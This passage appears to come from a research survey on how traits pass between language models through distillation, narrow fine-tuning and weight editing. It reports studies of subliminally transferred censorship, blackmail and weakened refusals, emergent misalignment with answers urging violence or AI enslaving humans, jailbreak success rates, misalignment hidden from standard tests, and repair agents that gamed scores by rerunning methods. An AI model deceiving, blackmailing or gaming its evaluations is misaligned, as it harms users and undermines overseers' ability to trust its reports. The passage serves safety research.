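Rosser and Lee tested filtering on OLMo's own data. They used LoRA to fine-tune the mid-trained 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of its SFT data, then chose seven behaviours that had become stronger. These included bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, a liberal lean, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

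For each behaviour, the researchers ranked the training examples by their likely influence, using methods that included a language model that read every example, a classifier based on the model's internal activations, and gradient-based estimates. They then retrained the model without the top 10% or 25% of examples. For every behaviour except refusal, this generally reduced the behaviour no more than removing the same number of examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording close to "your feelings are valid", yet the model used such wording just as often after the top 10% were removed. Deleting all the bold markers from the training text didn't reduce bold formatting either.

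The ranking methods do work when a behaviour has a distinct source. Rosser and Lee trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless examples, and it gave misaligned answers to 18.7% of test questions.

| 6,000 examples removed by | Risky examples among them | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Gradient-based estimate | 4,249 | 12.2% |
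| Classifier on activations | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

So poor detection probably doesn't explain the failures on OLMo's ordinary data. Rosser and Lee suspect that mid-training had already taught the model most of these behaviours as parts of an assistant's character, and that almost any chat data brings out the whole character. Training on coding problems alone produced the liberal lean and the both-sides framing, but it didn't increase refusal. Filtering worked somewhat better when the researchers started from a checkpoint from before mid-training.

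This evidence comes from a rough copy of the real training process. The model trained on the 1% sample gave usable assistant answers about half the time, compared with 98% for the released Olmo model. With more training, some behaviours might depend more on particular examples.

### A teacher that censors

Whether a student inherits political censorship matters in practice, because many companies would like to distil strong Chinese models. CTGT, a company that sells distilled models to financial firms, reported in July 2026 that censorship did not pass to the student. Yu and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning written by DeepSeek V4 Flash, then tested both models on 152 pairs of questions. Each pair matched a topic sensitive in China with a similar one elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward famine with the Holodomor in Ukraine. Models from four American laboratories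 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for censorship.

On the 76 most political pairs, DeepSeek's answers scored 45.5 points higher for the Chinese topic than for its match. For GPT-OSS, the gap was 0.4 points before training and −1.4 afterwards, not a significant change. Matching the questions was sensible, because otherwise a model that avoids all painful subjects would seem to censor Chinese topics specifically.

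According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, the company has a commercial interest in reassuring customers about distillation, although the models it sells don't use Chinese models. Semafor also notes that the result covers only one pair of models and doesn't show why the censorship didn't pass to the student.

The replication with open models found the opposite. Its teacher, a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion weights, denied about 44% of the documented facts in questions on sensitive Chinese topics. The student, a pre-trained Llama model with 3 billion weights, denied about 1% before training. It was trained on Qwen's answers to 20,000 general prompts. A filter flagged only four of these prompts as related to China, and with those four removed, the student still denied about 35% of the facts after training. Adding 660 prompts about China with an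 honest model's answers reduced this to about 5%.

These experiments differ in their prompts, student size and teacher, and any of those differences could explain the conflicting results. One plausible cause is that GPT-OSS had already been post-trained and had a settled way of answering political questions, whereas the Llama student had only been pre-trained.

*Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* gives this some support. The researchers trained models on 1,000 everyday answers from other companies' models, after removing every mention of an AI company or model. A large post-trained Qwen model called itself Claude in 40% of replies after training on Claude's answers, compared with 4% after training on human answers. But it didn't pick up Claude's political answers, and called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five samples, which Claude never did. The researchers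 ran each set-up only once and describe the political test as preliminary.

### Whether safe behaviour passes too

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested whether both harmful and safe tendencies can pass unnoticed from teacher to student. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 scenarios, one towards accepting a risk of human harm to reach a goal and one towards avoiding it. On a separate test of such choices, the first version avoided harm in 25% of cases and the second in 56%. Both then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only questions that every version had answered correctly.

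Students with different base models learned from these answers. A Qwen2.5 student avoided harm in 31% of cases after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and in 59% after learning from the harm-avoiding one. For IBM's Granite, the figures were 28% and 52%. A student of the unaltered Qwen3 fell in between, so both caution and recklessness passed to the students. Mistral teachers had a weaker effect, with hardly any on Granite. Later preference training made the students more cautious but didn't eliminate the difference between them.

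Tang and Yen found no consistent difference in how often the students refused harmful requests. But the teachers' refusal rates had barely differed, so this result doesn't rule out that refusal can pass from teacher to student.

Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a teacher's weakened refusal passes through harmless answers when teacher and student share a base. Their ratio divides the student's change by the teacher's:

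$$\tau=\frac{A_{\text{student of weakened teacher}}-A_{\text{student of intact teacher}}}{A_{\text{weakened teacher}}-A_{\text{intact teacher}}}$$

$A$ is the share of 100 harmful requests that lead to an unsafe answer. For the most weakened Qwen2.5 teacher, $\tau$ was (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or 0.61. For Llama-2, $\tau$ reached only 0.32, and almost nothing passed to the student until the teacher was badly compromised. The student of an intact teacher is an important control because distillation can reduce safety even when the teacher has no fault to pass on. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distilling ordinary tasks made students comply more with harmful requests, and that the template around each prompt made this worse.

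Distillation can also make agents less safe in a way that ordinary tests would miss. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that a student trained on cleaned-up records from an unsafe teacher became more destructive when its instructions were ambiguous. The student still mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions, and its scores on knowledge and mathematics tests stayed within three points of the baseline.

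Training directly on a safe teacher's refusals can also fail. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three students on the answers OpenAI's o1-mini gave to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts (requests designed to get round a model's safety training) in ten languages. It then measured how often new jailbreak prompts succeeded against the students.

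| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, the teacher | 3.1% | – |
| Llama 3, 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% |

The rise for Llama was not significant, but the other rises were. About a third of the teacher's answers were borderline cases that discussed a sensitive subject carefully instead of simply refusing, and a student may learn from these to discuss the subject but not to do so carefully. When the researchers removed the borderline answers, success rates fell below their original level for two students. All three students also lost 5 to 8 points on school mathematics.

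Methods designed to transfer safety do better. *SafeSteer* (2026) used on-policy distillation from a teacher that refused nearly everything. The student acquired the teacher's safety without its tendency to refuse harmless requests. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) also used on-policy distillation, to transfer safety from a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher to a 3-billion-parameter Llama, and added a second loss to preserve usefulness. Removing that loss made the student less useful and less robust to attack.

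A student can also gain one kind of safety and lose another. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from a reasoning teacher leaked private information in 50% of cases under one attack, compared with 97% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. But the distilled models refused 32% of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.5% for the ordinary models.

### What decides whether a trait passes

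A shared base seems to matter most when the training text has little meaning. Number sequences have almost no content that two unrelated models would interpret in the same way, so any effect has to come from how one network's weights connect its outputs. Ordinary answers also have a style, and models from different companies have learned similar associations with it from similar web text. In the self-identification study, rewriting Claude's answers in caveman language removed nearly all the effect in two of three students. But style can't be the only way a trait passes to the student, because Tang and Yen still found their effect after another model rewrote the answers.

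Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, provide the best evidence on the role of prompts. They misaligned each teacher on one combination of subject and task, such as medical advice or summaries of financial text, and distilled it into a student with the same base model. With the teacher held fixed, changing the prompts changed how much misalignment the student picked up. But the teacher determined where the misalignment appeared, which was mainly on the kind of task where the teacher had learned it. A developer therefore can't confine a teacher's fault to the subjects in the student's training data.

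In Askin and colleagues' experiments, students picked up misalignment even through on-policy distillation, and more strongly than through SFT on the teacher's text. Tang and Yen also found transfer under on-policy distillation, though the gaps between their students shrank to 7 and 9 points. MOPD therefore carries the same risk, because every specialist shares the student's base. Transfer can also help developers, since distillation from an aligned teacher restored alignment in Askin and colleagues' misaligned students.

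Whether a trait passes also depends on the trait, but no simple rule separates those that pass from those that don't. Censorship and blackmail each passed to one student but not to another. A trait probably passes more easily when the student has no strong competing habit, as the political results suggest. Post-training gives only partial protection, since the Nemotron student had been post-trained and still picked up blackmail.

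The amount of teacher data alone does not reliably predict how strongly a trait passes to the student. When the Google DeepMind researchers mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers at random, date confusion rose steadily with Gemini's share, but blackmail appeared with relatively few Gemini answers. Gemini's responses to 89 safety-related prompts, under 1% of the data, were enough to increase blackmail. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* held the amount of data fixed and chose examples by how much more likely they were under the teacher's hidden prompt. In all six combinations of model and trait, students trained on these examples took up the preference more strongly than students trained on random ones.

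A few tokens within an answer can carry much of the trait. Tang and Yen excluded from training the 2% of positions where their two teachers would have chosen different next tokens, many of them ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". The gap between the Granite students fell from 23 points to 10, and the gap between the Qwen students fell from 28 to 20. Excluding the same number of random positions reduced neither gap by more than a point.

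## Experiments on unwanted changes from narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model for one narrow purpose can also cause unwanted behaviour, even without a teacher model. Besides losing ordinary abilities, which earlier experiments covered, the model may stop refusing dangerous requests or start giving harmful answers to harmless questions.

### Weaker refusals after harmless training

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with serious harm. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that later fine-tuning can weaken this training by accident. Fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets made models less safe, though to a lesser degree than fine-tuning on harmful data.

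Researchers still treat the loss of safety from harmless fine-tuning as an open problem. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models on school mathematics substantially reduced their safety. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier studies in which training on 100 harmless examples severely damaged safety. A filter for harmful content can't catch such examples because they contain none. *DataShield* (2026) proposes a way to find the riskiest examples before training, and notes that the mechanism behind the damage is still poorly understood.

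The evidence on newer models is more reassuring but limited. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, on harmful datasets and on control datasets with the same prompts but good answers. Training on the control datasets caused almost no increase in misbehaviour, including help with dangerous requests. But the models were trained with only one pass over the data at a low learning rate, and ordinary datasets may not resemble these controls.

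### Harmful answers to ordinary questions

Emergent misalignment is a different problem, in which training on a narrow task makes a model give harmful answers to harmless questions on other subjects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported the effect in February 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comment. The users in these examples hadn't asked for flaws, and nothing in the data mentioned security.

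The resulting model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new coding tasks. Betley and colleagues then asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. The researchers discarded incoherent answers and counted the rest as misaligned if their alignment score was below 30. Of the fine-tuned model's answers, 20% were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. Some recommended violence, and others claimed that AI should enslave humans.

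Three control models did not show similar behaviour:

- One learned secure code.
- One learned the same insecure code, but the user in each example had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class.
- One learned to comply with harmful requests. It did so, but it didn't become broadly misaligned. The insecure-code model, by contrast, usually still refused such requests.

The second control is the most informative because the code was identical. Betley and colleagues concluded that the effect depends on the intent the answers seem to reveal. A referee suggested instead, in Nature's *Peer Review File*, that the educational prompts give the model a strong harmless context, which prevents the behaviour from spreading. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

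### How the effect varies

Among OpenAI's models, stronger ones showed more misalignment. After training on insecure code, the rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and 20% for GPT-4o, and it was lower for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. Other groups found the effect with bad advice in place of code. In their replies to the referees, Betley and colleagues give these rates from work by James Chua and others:

| Training data | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B |
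|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 48% | 18% |
| Bad legal advice | 40% | 5% |
| Bad security advice | 51% | 14% |

The form of the question also matters, so a developer who tests only in ordinary chat could miss misalignment. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 14,927 number sequences written by a copy of the model that had been told to be evil. The sequences were full of numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The trained model gave the most misaligned answers when the test questions were formatted like the training data. Asking for answers as Python text also raised the rate of misaligned answers in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected.

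Domingues and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with eight models and 13 datasets under one procedure. They measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and left out test questions on the subject of the training data. If $r$ is the rate of a behaviour before training and $r'$ the rate after, the shift is

$$\Delta = \frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

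A rise from 0 to 0.2 and a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 both give a shift of 0.2. The table shows averages over the 13 datasets. Capability is the average score on three tests, covering science questions, mathematics and instruction-following.

| Model | Shift | Coherent answers (points) | Capability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3, 14B | 0.565 | −23.0 | −6.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 0.306 | −11.1 | −1.7 |
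| Qwen3, 8B | 0.236 | −26.5 | +1.0 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 0.220 | −14.2 | +1.3 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0.217 | −16.7 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3, 32B | 0.197 | −12.9 | +0.6 |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 0.079 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8, 27B | 0.001 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

Size doesn't predict the shift here, unlike in OpenAI's models. The two newest models changed least, but for Qwen3.8 this may be due to the method. Domingues and colleagues used LoRA, which altered the attention weights in only 16 of the model's 64 layers because the other 48 have a different design. Gemma 4's average shift was low, but its shift in deception was 0.425. The models' deception rates before training were between 0.46 and 0.70, so this is a rise of roughly 13 to 23 percentage points.

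### Competing explanations

Researchers at OpenAI found that training on insecure code strengthens an internal feature they call a "toxic persona". If one such feature influences many kinds of answer, strengthening it in one domain would affect answers in others. This is compatible with the explanation based on intent, since a malicious assistant would write flawed code that nobody asked for.

Jeremiah Giordani argues in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. That can't be the whole explanation, because models without safety training also become misaligned. Betley and colleagues found high rates of misalignment in a pre-trained Qwen model, but their test is hard to interpret. The model answered everything with code, so they had to put the questions inside a web-app template, and a reply that opens a window reading "join my cult"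 could count as either insecure code or misalignment. OpenAI's researchers got a clearer result, finding more misalignment in a version of o3-mini without safety training than in the safety-trained one.

A model might be able to learn the narrow task without the broader change. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for such a solution by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well and stayed better aligned on other subjects. They could also partly predict from the original model's activations which test questions would get misaligned answers, so the pattern of misalignment depends on what the model was like before fine-tuning.

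Domingues and colleagues point out that nobody has yet tested these explanations against one another, because each is based on different models, data and training methods.

### Doubts about the size of the effect

The referee also objected that on 48 further questions Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance, every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 3% of the time or less. Betley and colleagues replied by reporting much higher rates for GPT-4.1 and argued that the existence of the effect matters more than its exact size. The referee also suspected that random sampling contributed to the effect, but it persisted when the researchers made GPT-4o's sampling less random.

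Rates this low are hard to interpret because they depend on the scoring. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers with different judges and cut-offs and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on harmless but odd data. Training on unpopular aesthetic preferences led to 5.88% misaligned answers, and training on toilet-themed text led to 4.52%. A rate of a few per cent may therefore arise because the data is unusual, not because it is harmful. Unusual data is unlikely to explain GPT-4.1's 48%, though Gupta and colleagues tested only one small model.

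The original dataset has a much weaker effect on open models. Insecure code produced an average rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions across the eight models that Domingues and colleagues tested. Discrimination still rose by 0.18 on their scale, so those questions can miss a real change. They can also miss differences between models. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

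Another difficulty is that six of the eight models in the table above gave far fewer coherent answers after training. The misalignment scores leave out incoherent answers, so for these models the scores cover a smaller and possibly unrepresentative set of answers. Ministral also lost capability, which may account for part of its large shift. But Gemma 3 4B lost almost as much and had a much smaller shift, so lost capability can't be the main cause in general.

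*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how stable the effect is. Misaligned models at first seemed to recover after a few good examples, but this was largely an artefact of differences in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly move the models in and out of misalignment. They conclude that superficial properties of the data may explain part of the effect.

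### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest idea for limiting unwanted changes is to stop training early. Betley and colleagues tested a Qwen coding model every ten training steps. Models trained on insecure code began to differ in alignment from those trained on secure code after about 40 steps. Their coding had already begun to differ by then, but the insecure-code model was still getting better at its task, so stopping then would lose part of what the developer wanted to teach.

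Diluting the harmful examples with harmless ones helps prevent misalignment, but the safe proportion depends on the data. OpenAI's researchers found that misalignment appeared once about 75% of the examples were insecure code, but with bad medical advice 25% was enough. In Rosser and Lee's experiment with risky financial advice, 50% was enough.

A developer who doesn't know which examples are harmful can add a safeguard to the training itself. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), David Kaczér and colleagues compared several. One adds a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model:

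$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{new model},\ \text{original model})$$

The penalty reduced misalignment, but it substantially impaired learning when the new task required very different behaviour. This is expected because a model that rarely gets a task right can't master it without diverging far from its original behaviour.

Kaczér and colleagues got the best results by mixing carefully selected safety data into the training set. The models became less misaligned and could still learn harmless tasks. The extra training computation was proportional to the amount of data added, and selecting the data took a further one-time computation. Data from general subjects worked better than data from the task's own subject. The method didn't stop a model from learning harmful behaviour within the task itself, so a model trained on bad medical advice would still give bad medical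 advice. Steering the model's activations during training also reduced misalignment, without harming performance on the benign tasks tested.

Inoculation prompting changes only the prompts. During training, the developer adds an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, for example by telling the model it is a malicious assistant. The harmful answers then fit the instruction, so training has less effect on how the model behaves without it. The developer removes the instruction after training. The educational control in the insecure-code experiment worked similarly.

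Two papers from October 2025 with the main title *Inoculation Prompting* introduced the method. The one by Nevan Wichers and colleagues includes a small test of whether the model still learns the wanted behaviour. The training answers were playful and brief, and the training prompts asked for brevity. When later given neutral prompts, the model was almost as playful as one trained without that instruction, but had picked up almost none of the brevity. When an instruction made the model show more of a trait than the training answers did, training could even reduce the trait below its original level.

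The unwanted behaviour is still easy to bring back. In the other paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Daniel Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code with an inoculation prompt. The model rarely gave misaligned answers by default, but telling it that it was evil restored them. Telling it that it wrote code, secure or insecure, also partly restored them, and a user might well do this by chance. Domingues and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which other common remedies also hid misalignment from standard tests without removing it.

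The method also depends on the prompt drawing out the behaviour before training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such prompts often failed to draw out bad advice, possibly because the original model refused to follow them.

### Automated repair of known failures

Developers can also train a model specifically to correct a fault. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study published in August, used AI agents to do this. It followed *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), which used an agent to reduce sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak.

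Chen and colleagues chose ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each, they picked an open model of 2 to 7 billion weights that had the problem. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods for up to 48 hours. Each method got about half an hour of training on one processor. The agents couldn't use a stronger model's answers as training data.

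Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each one, a method was scored by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result it closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which penalises uneven progress. If a method closes 64%, 64% and 1% of three gaps, the ordinary average is 43%, but the geometric mean is 16%. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and, in a further test, reduced the failure in almost all of the simulated conversations. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over.

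To check for side effects, Chen and colleagues tested general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following. They rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for the repaired model lay entirely below that for the original. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a method could pass despite a drop of just under about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following fell in all ten repaired models, by 9.5 to 12.0 points in five of them, and mathematics fell by 10 points in the model repaired for reward hacking. No single drop was statistically clear, but if rises and falls in instruction-following were equally likely, all ten models would fall by chance only once in 1,024 times. The runs shared test questions and some starting models, which makes ten falls by chance more likely than that, but the repairs probably impaired instruction-following.

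According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't direct. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours to write a proposal and couldn't revise it after seeing results. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it partly reflects luck. The researchers' 30 ideas also covered only seven of the ten failures, and an idea that failed the check on side effects normally counted as zero. For deception, the best human and agent ideas were both based on training the model to give its own honest answers even under pressure.

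About three quarters of the agents' methods trained the model on text it had written, which fits the earlier evidence that such training causes less forgetting. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by rerunning a method to get a higher score by chance. None of the reported methods came from cheating.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early checkpoint of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, working on all ten failures at once. Chen and colleagues rejected any attempt that significantly worsened one of the ten, made the model refuse more harmless requests or made it more aware of being tested. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The repair needed only about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet 5 had optimised its data for this same kind of test, and Chen and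 colleagues didn't check whether any of their repairs last through extensive RL on other tasks.

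## Studies that change a model from the inside

The repairs described so far work through training data, so developers don't need to know where in the network a fault lies. Some researchers instead try to find the weights or internal signals behind a fact or behaviour and change only those. If this worked reliably, a developer could correct a model without risking its other abilities.

### Why it is hard to change only one thing

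As a transformer processes a token, it carries a long list of numbers, the activations, from layer to layer, and each layer adds to them. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of these activations. Researchers call these directions features. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can store more features than they have neurons if few features are active at once. This arrangement, which they called superposition, makes editing harder because not every feature can have its own neuron.

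Suppose two neurons store three features, A, B and C, as directions 120 degrees apart. When A is fully active, a reading along B or C gives −0.5 instead of 0. If a researcher deletes everything along A's direction, B's reading falls from 1 to 0.75, and B and C now cancel out when they are equally active. The overlaps are smaller in a large network. With 4,096 neurons, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.016. Even so, a change to one feature can slightly affect many others.

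A behaviour can also have several causes, so disabling one component may leave the behaviour in place. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and colleagues disabled single attention layers and found that later layers partly made up for the loss.

### Tracing and rewriting a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they run the model three times:

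1. Run it normally and record the activations. The model predicts "Seattle".
2. Add random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the activations of one layer at one token, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

On 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. The most effective restoration in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the feed-forward networks (FFNs) contributed up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. Meng and colleagues hypothesised that middle-layer FFNs retrieve facts about the subject and that attention in later layers copies those facts to the end of the prompt.

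They tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the second weight matrix of an FFN, $W$, as a memory that turns a key (the vector that enters it) into a value (the vector that leaves it). To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME works as follows:

1. Run the model on "Space Needle" after a series of short random texts, and average the vectors that enter $W$ at the last token of the name. This gives the key $k_*$.
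2. Use gradient descent to find a value $v_*$ that makes the model complete a prompt about the Space Needle's location with "Paris". A KL penalty on the prompt "Space Needle is a" helps preserve what else the model associates with the subject.
3. Change $W$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$, with as little effect as possible on other keys.

The last step has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

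The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, records how much ordinary text uses each direction among the keys. Suppose there are two directions, $C$ has 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $k_*$ is (1, 1). Then $C^{-1}k_*$ is (0.1, 10). The edit adds the whole correction $v_*-Wk_*$ to the output for the key (1, 1), 0.1/10.1 of it, or 1%, for (1, 0), and 99% for (0, 1). ROME thus puts nearly all of the change in the direction that ordinary text seldom uses. EWC relies on the same principle, but ROME changes only one matrix, so it can include the cross terms that EWC leaves out.

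Meng and colleagues tested ROME on thousands of false facts, one at a time. The first two columns below give the share of cases where the model assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one. The last column gives the share of prompts about similar subjects where the true answer stayed more probable than the new one.

| GPT-2 XL | Edited fact | Same fact, reworded | Similar subjects |
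|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Same, with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

These are strong results for a change to one matrix, but the edit works in only one direction. Stopping the model from naming the Space Needle as Seattle's iconic landmark takes a second edit. The edit also leaves a trace, because every row of the matrix that ROME adds is a multiple of the same vector. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how an inspector may use this to identify the edited layer.

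### Where a fact sits and where to edit it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits work best in the layers where causal tracing locates a fact, and found that tracing results barely help predict an edit's success. The study compared tracing and editing results for each of 652 facts that the 6-billion-weight GPT-J knew. Tracing placed many of these facts outside the layers that ROME and similar methods edit, yet those methods still edited them successfully. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

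ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods, including fine-tuning, and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

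They suggest this is because every layer adds to the same running total, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Tracing shows where information passes through the network, but not where a change will take effect. It still helped Meng and colleagues choose which token to target. However, a successful edit is weak evidence that the edited weights had stored the fact.

### Consequences, realistic tests and repeated edits

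A model edited to say that the Space Needle is in Paris should also say that it is in France and give Paris time as its local time. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Roi Cohen and colleagues found that editing methods often failed to make such changes consistently, and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. This is unsurprising because ROME optimises the answer to one kind of question and has no step that works out which other answers should change.

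Outside the usual tests, an edited model often gets even the direct question wrong. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, used six methods to correct a 7-billion-weight Llama 2's wrong answers to questions. On average, 38.5% of the corrections succeeded, whereas earlier evaluations had reported about 96%. The success rate was 58.5% for ROME, 61.1% for a form of fine-tuning and 1.2% for a method called GRACE.

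Most of the difference came from two features of the older tests. They fed the model the correct answer's tokens as it went along, so an early mistake couldn't lead to others, and they cut its answer off at the length of the correct one. One edited model, asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" repeatedly, which would pass the older tests. On an 8-billion-weight Llama 3, ROME scored 95.4% when the researchers cut answers to the right length and 47.8% when the model's output ended on its own. Part of the drop therefore reflects trouble ending an answer, which a user would notice even though the new fact may still be in the weights.

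Repeated editing does much more damage. After 1,000 edits in a row, the success rate averaged 9.3% across all methods and three models, and ROME's was 0.1%. Fine-tuning kept 40.5% of its corrections but changed most of the models' answers to unrelated questions.

The formula for ROME helps explain this. $C$ protects the keys of ordinary text, but it doesn't include the keys of earlier edits. Suppose a second edit to the small example above has the key (−1, 1). It changes the output for the first edit's key, (1, 1), by 98% (9.9/10.1) of its own correction, which overwrites the first fact. Solving for both edits together would get both right, but it would change the output for the common key (1, 0) by half the difference between the two corrections. A real matrix has thousands of directions, so it takes more edits to fill the space.

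### Newer editing methods

Meng and colleagues described ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not for large-scale use. They followed it with MEMIT, which makes many edits at once and spreads them over several layers. Yang and colleagues found that MEMIT did best when it made all the edits in one batch, but no method they tried in batches reached 30% on 1,000 edits.

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that batch editing still works at 10,000 edits, where it far outperforms existing methods that edit one fact after another. It proposes a sequential method that, after each edit, produces exactly the same model as applying all the edits so far in a single batch. This would remove the penalty for making edits one at a time, but not the other weaknesses of batch editing.

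Another approach restricts each change to directions that existing knowledge doesn't use, known as the null space. In the small example, if ordinary text used only the first direction, a change confined to the second would leave every ordinary output unchanged. *AlphaEdit* (2025), by Junfeng Fang and colleagues, works this way, and *LOKI* (2026) does so without storing extra data or adding weights. The protection depends on how well the sample of old keys represents all of the model's existing knowledge.

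Other 2026 methods address particular failures. *HiEdit* (2026) found that existing methods began to lose general and previously edited knowledge after about 5,000 of 20,000 edits. It uses RL to choose which layers to change for each fact. In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, Jung, Son and Lim (2026) found that editors overfit to the wording of the edited prompt. Their method adds preference training and replays earlier edits. In *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, Jung, Lee and Lim (2026) instead retrieve the new fact when a question needs it and lower the probability of the model's old answer. They report outperforming existing lifelong editing methods on three benchmarks.

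These editing methods are hard to rank because the number of edits a model tolerates depends heavily on the test. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) measured instruction-following in edited models. Its own method, RoSE, scored 67.3% after 20 consecutive edits to an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, but 59.2% after 40. Studies that report success after thousands of edits don't necessarily contradict this, since a model can recall a fact in a fixed format and still fail to use it as instructed.

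### Implanting a fact with synthetic documents

A developer can also write a fact into a model without choosing any weights. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways of getting a 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 to accept a false fact, for example that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F:

- a system prompt, the most convincing of 20;
- AlphaEdit;
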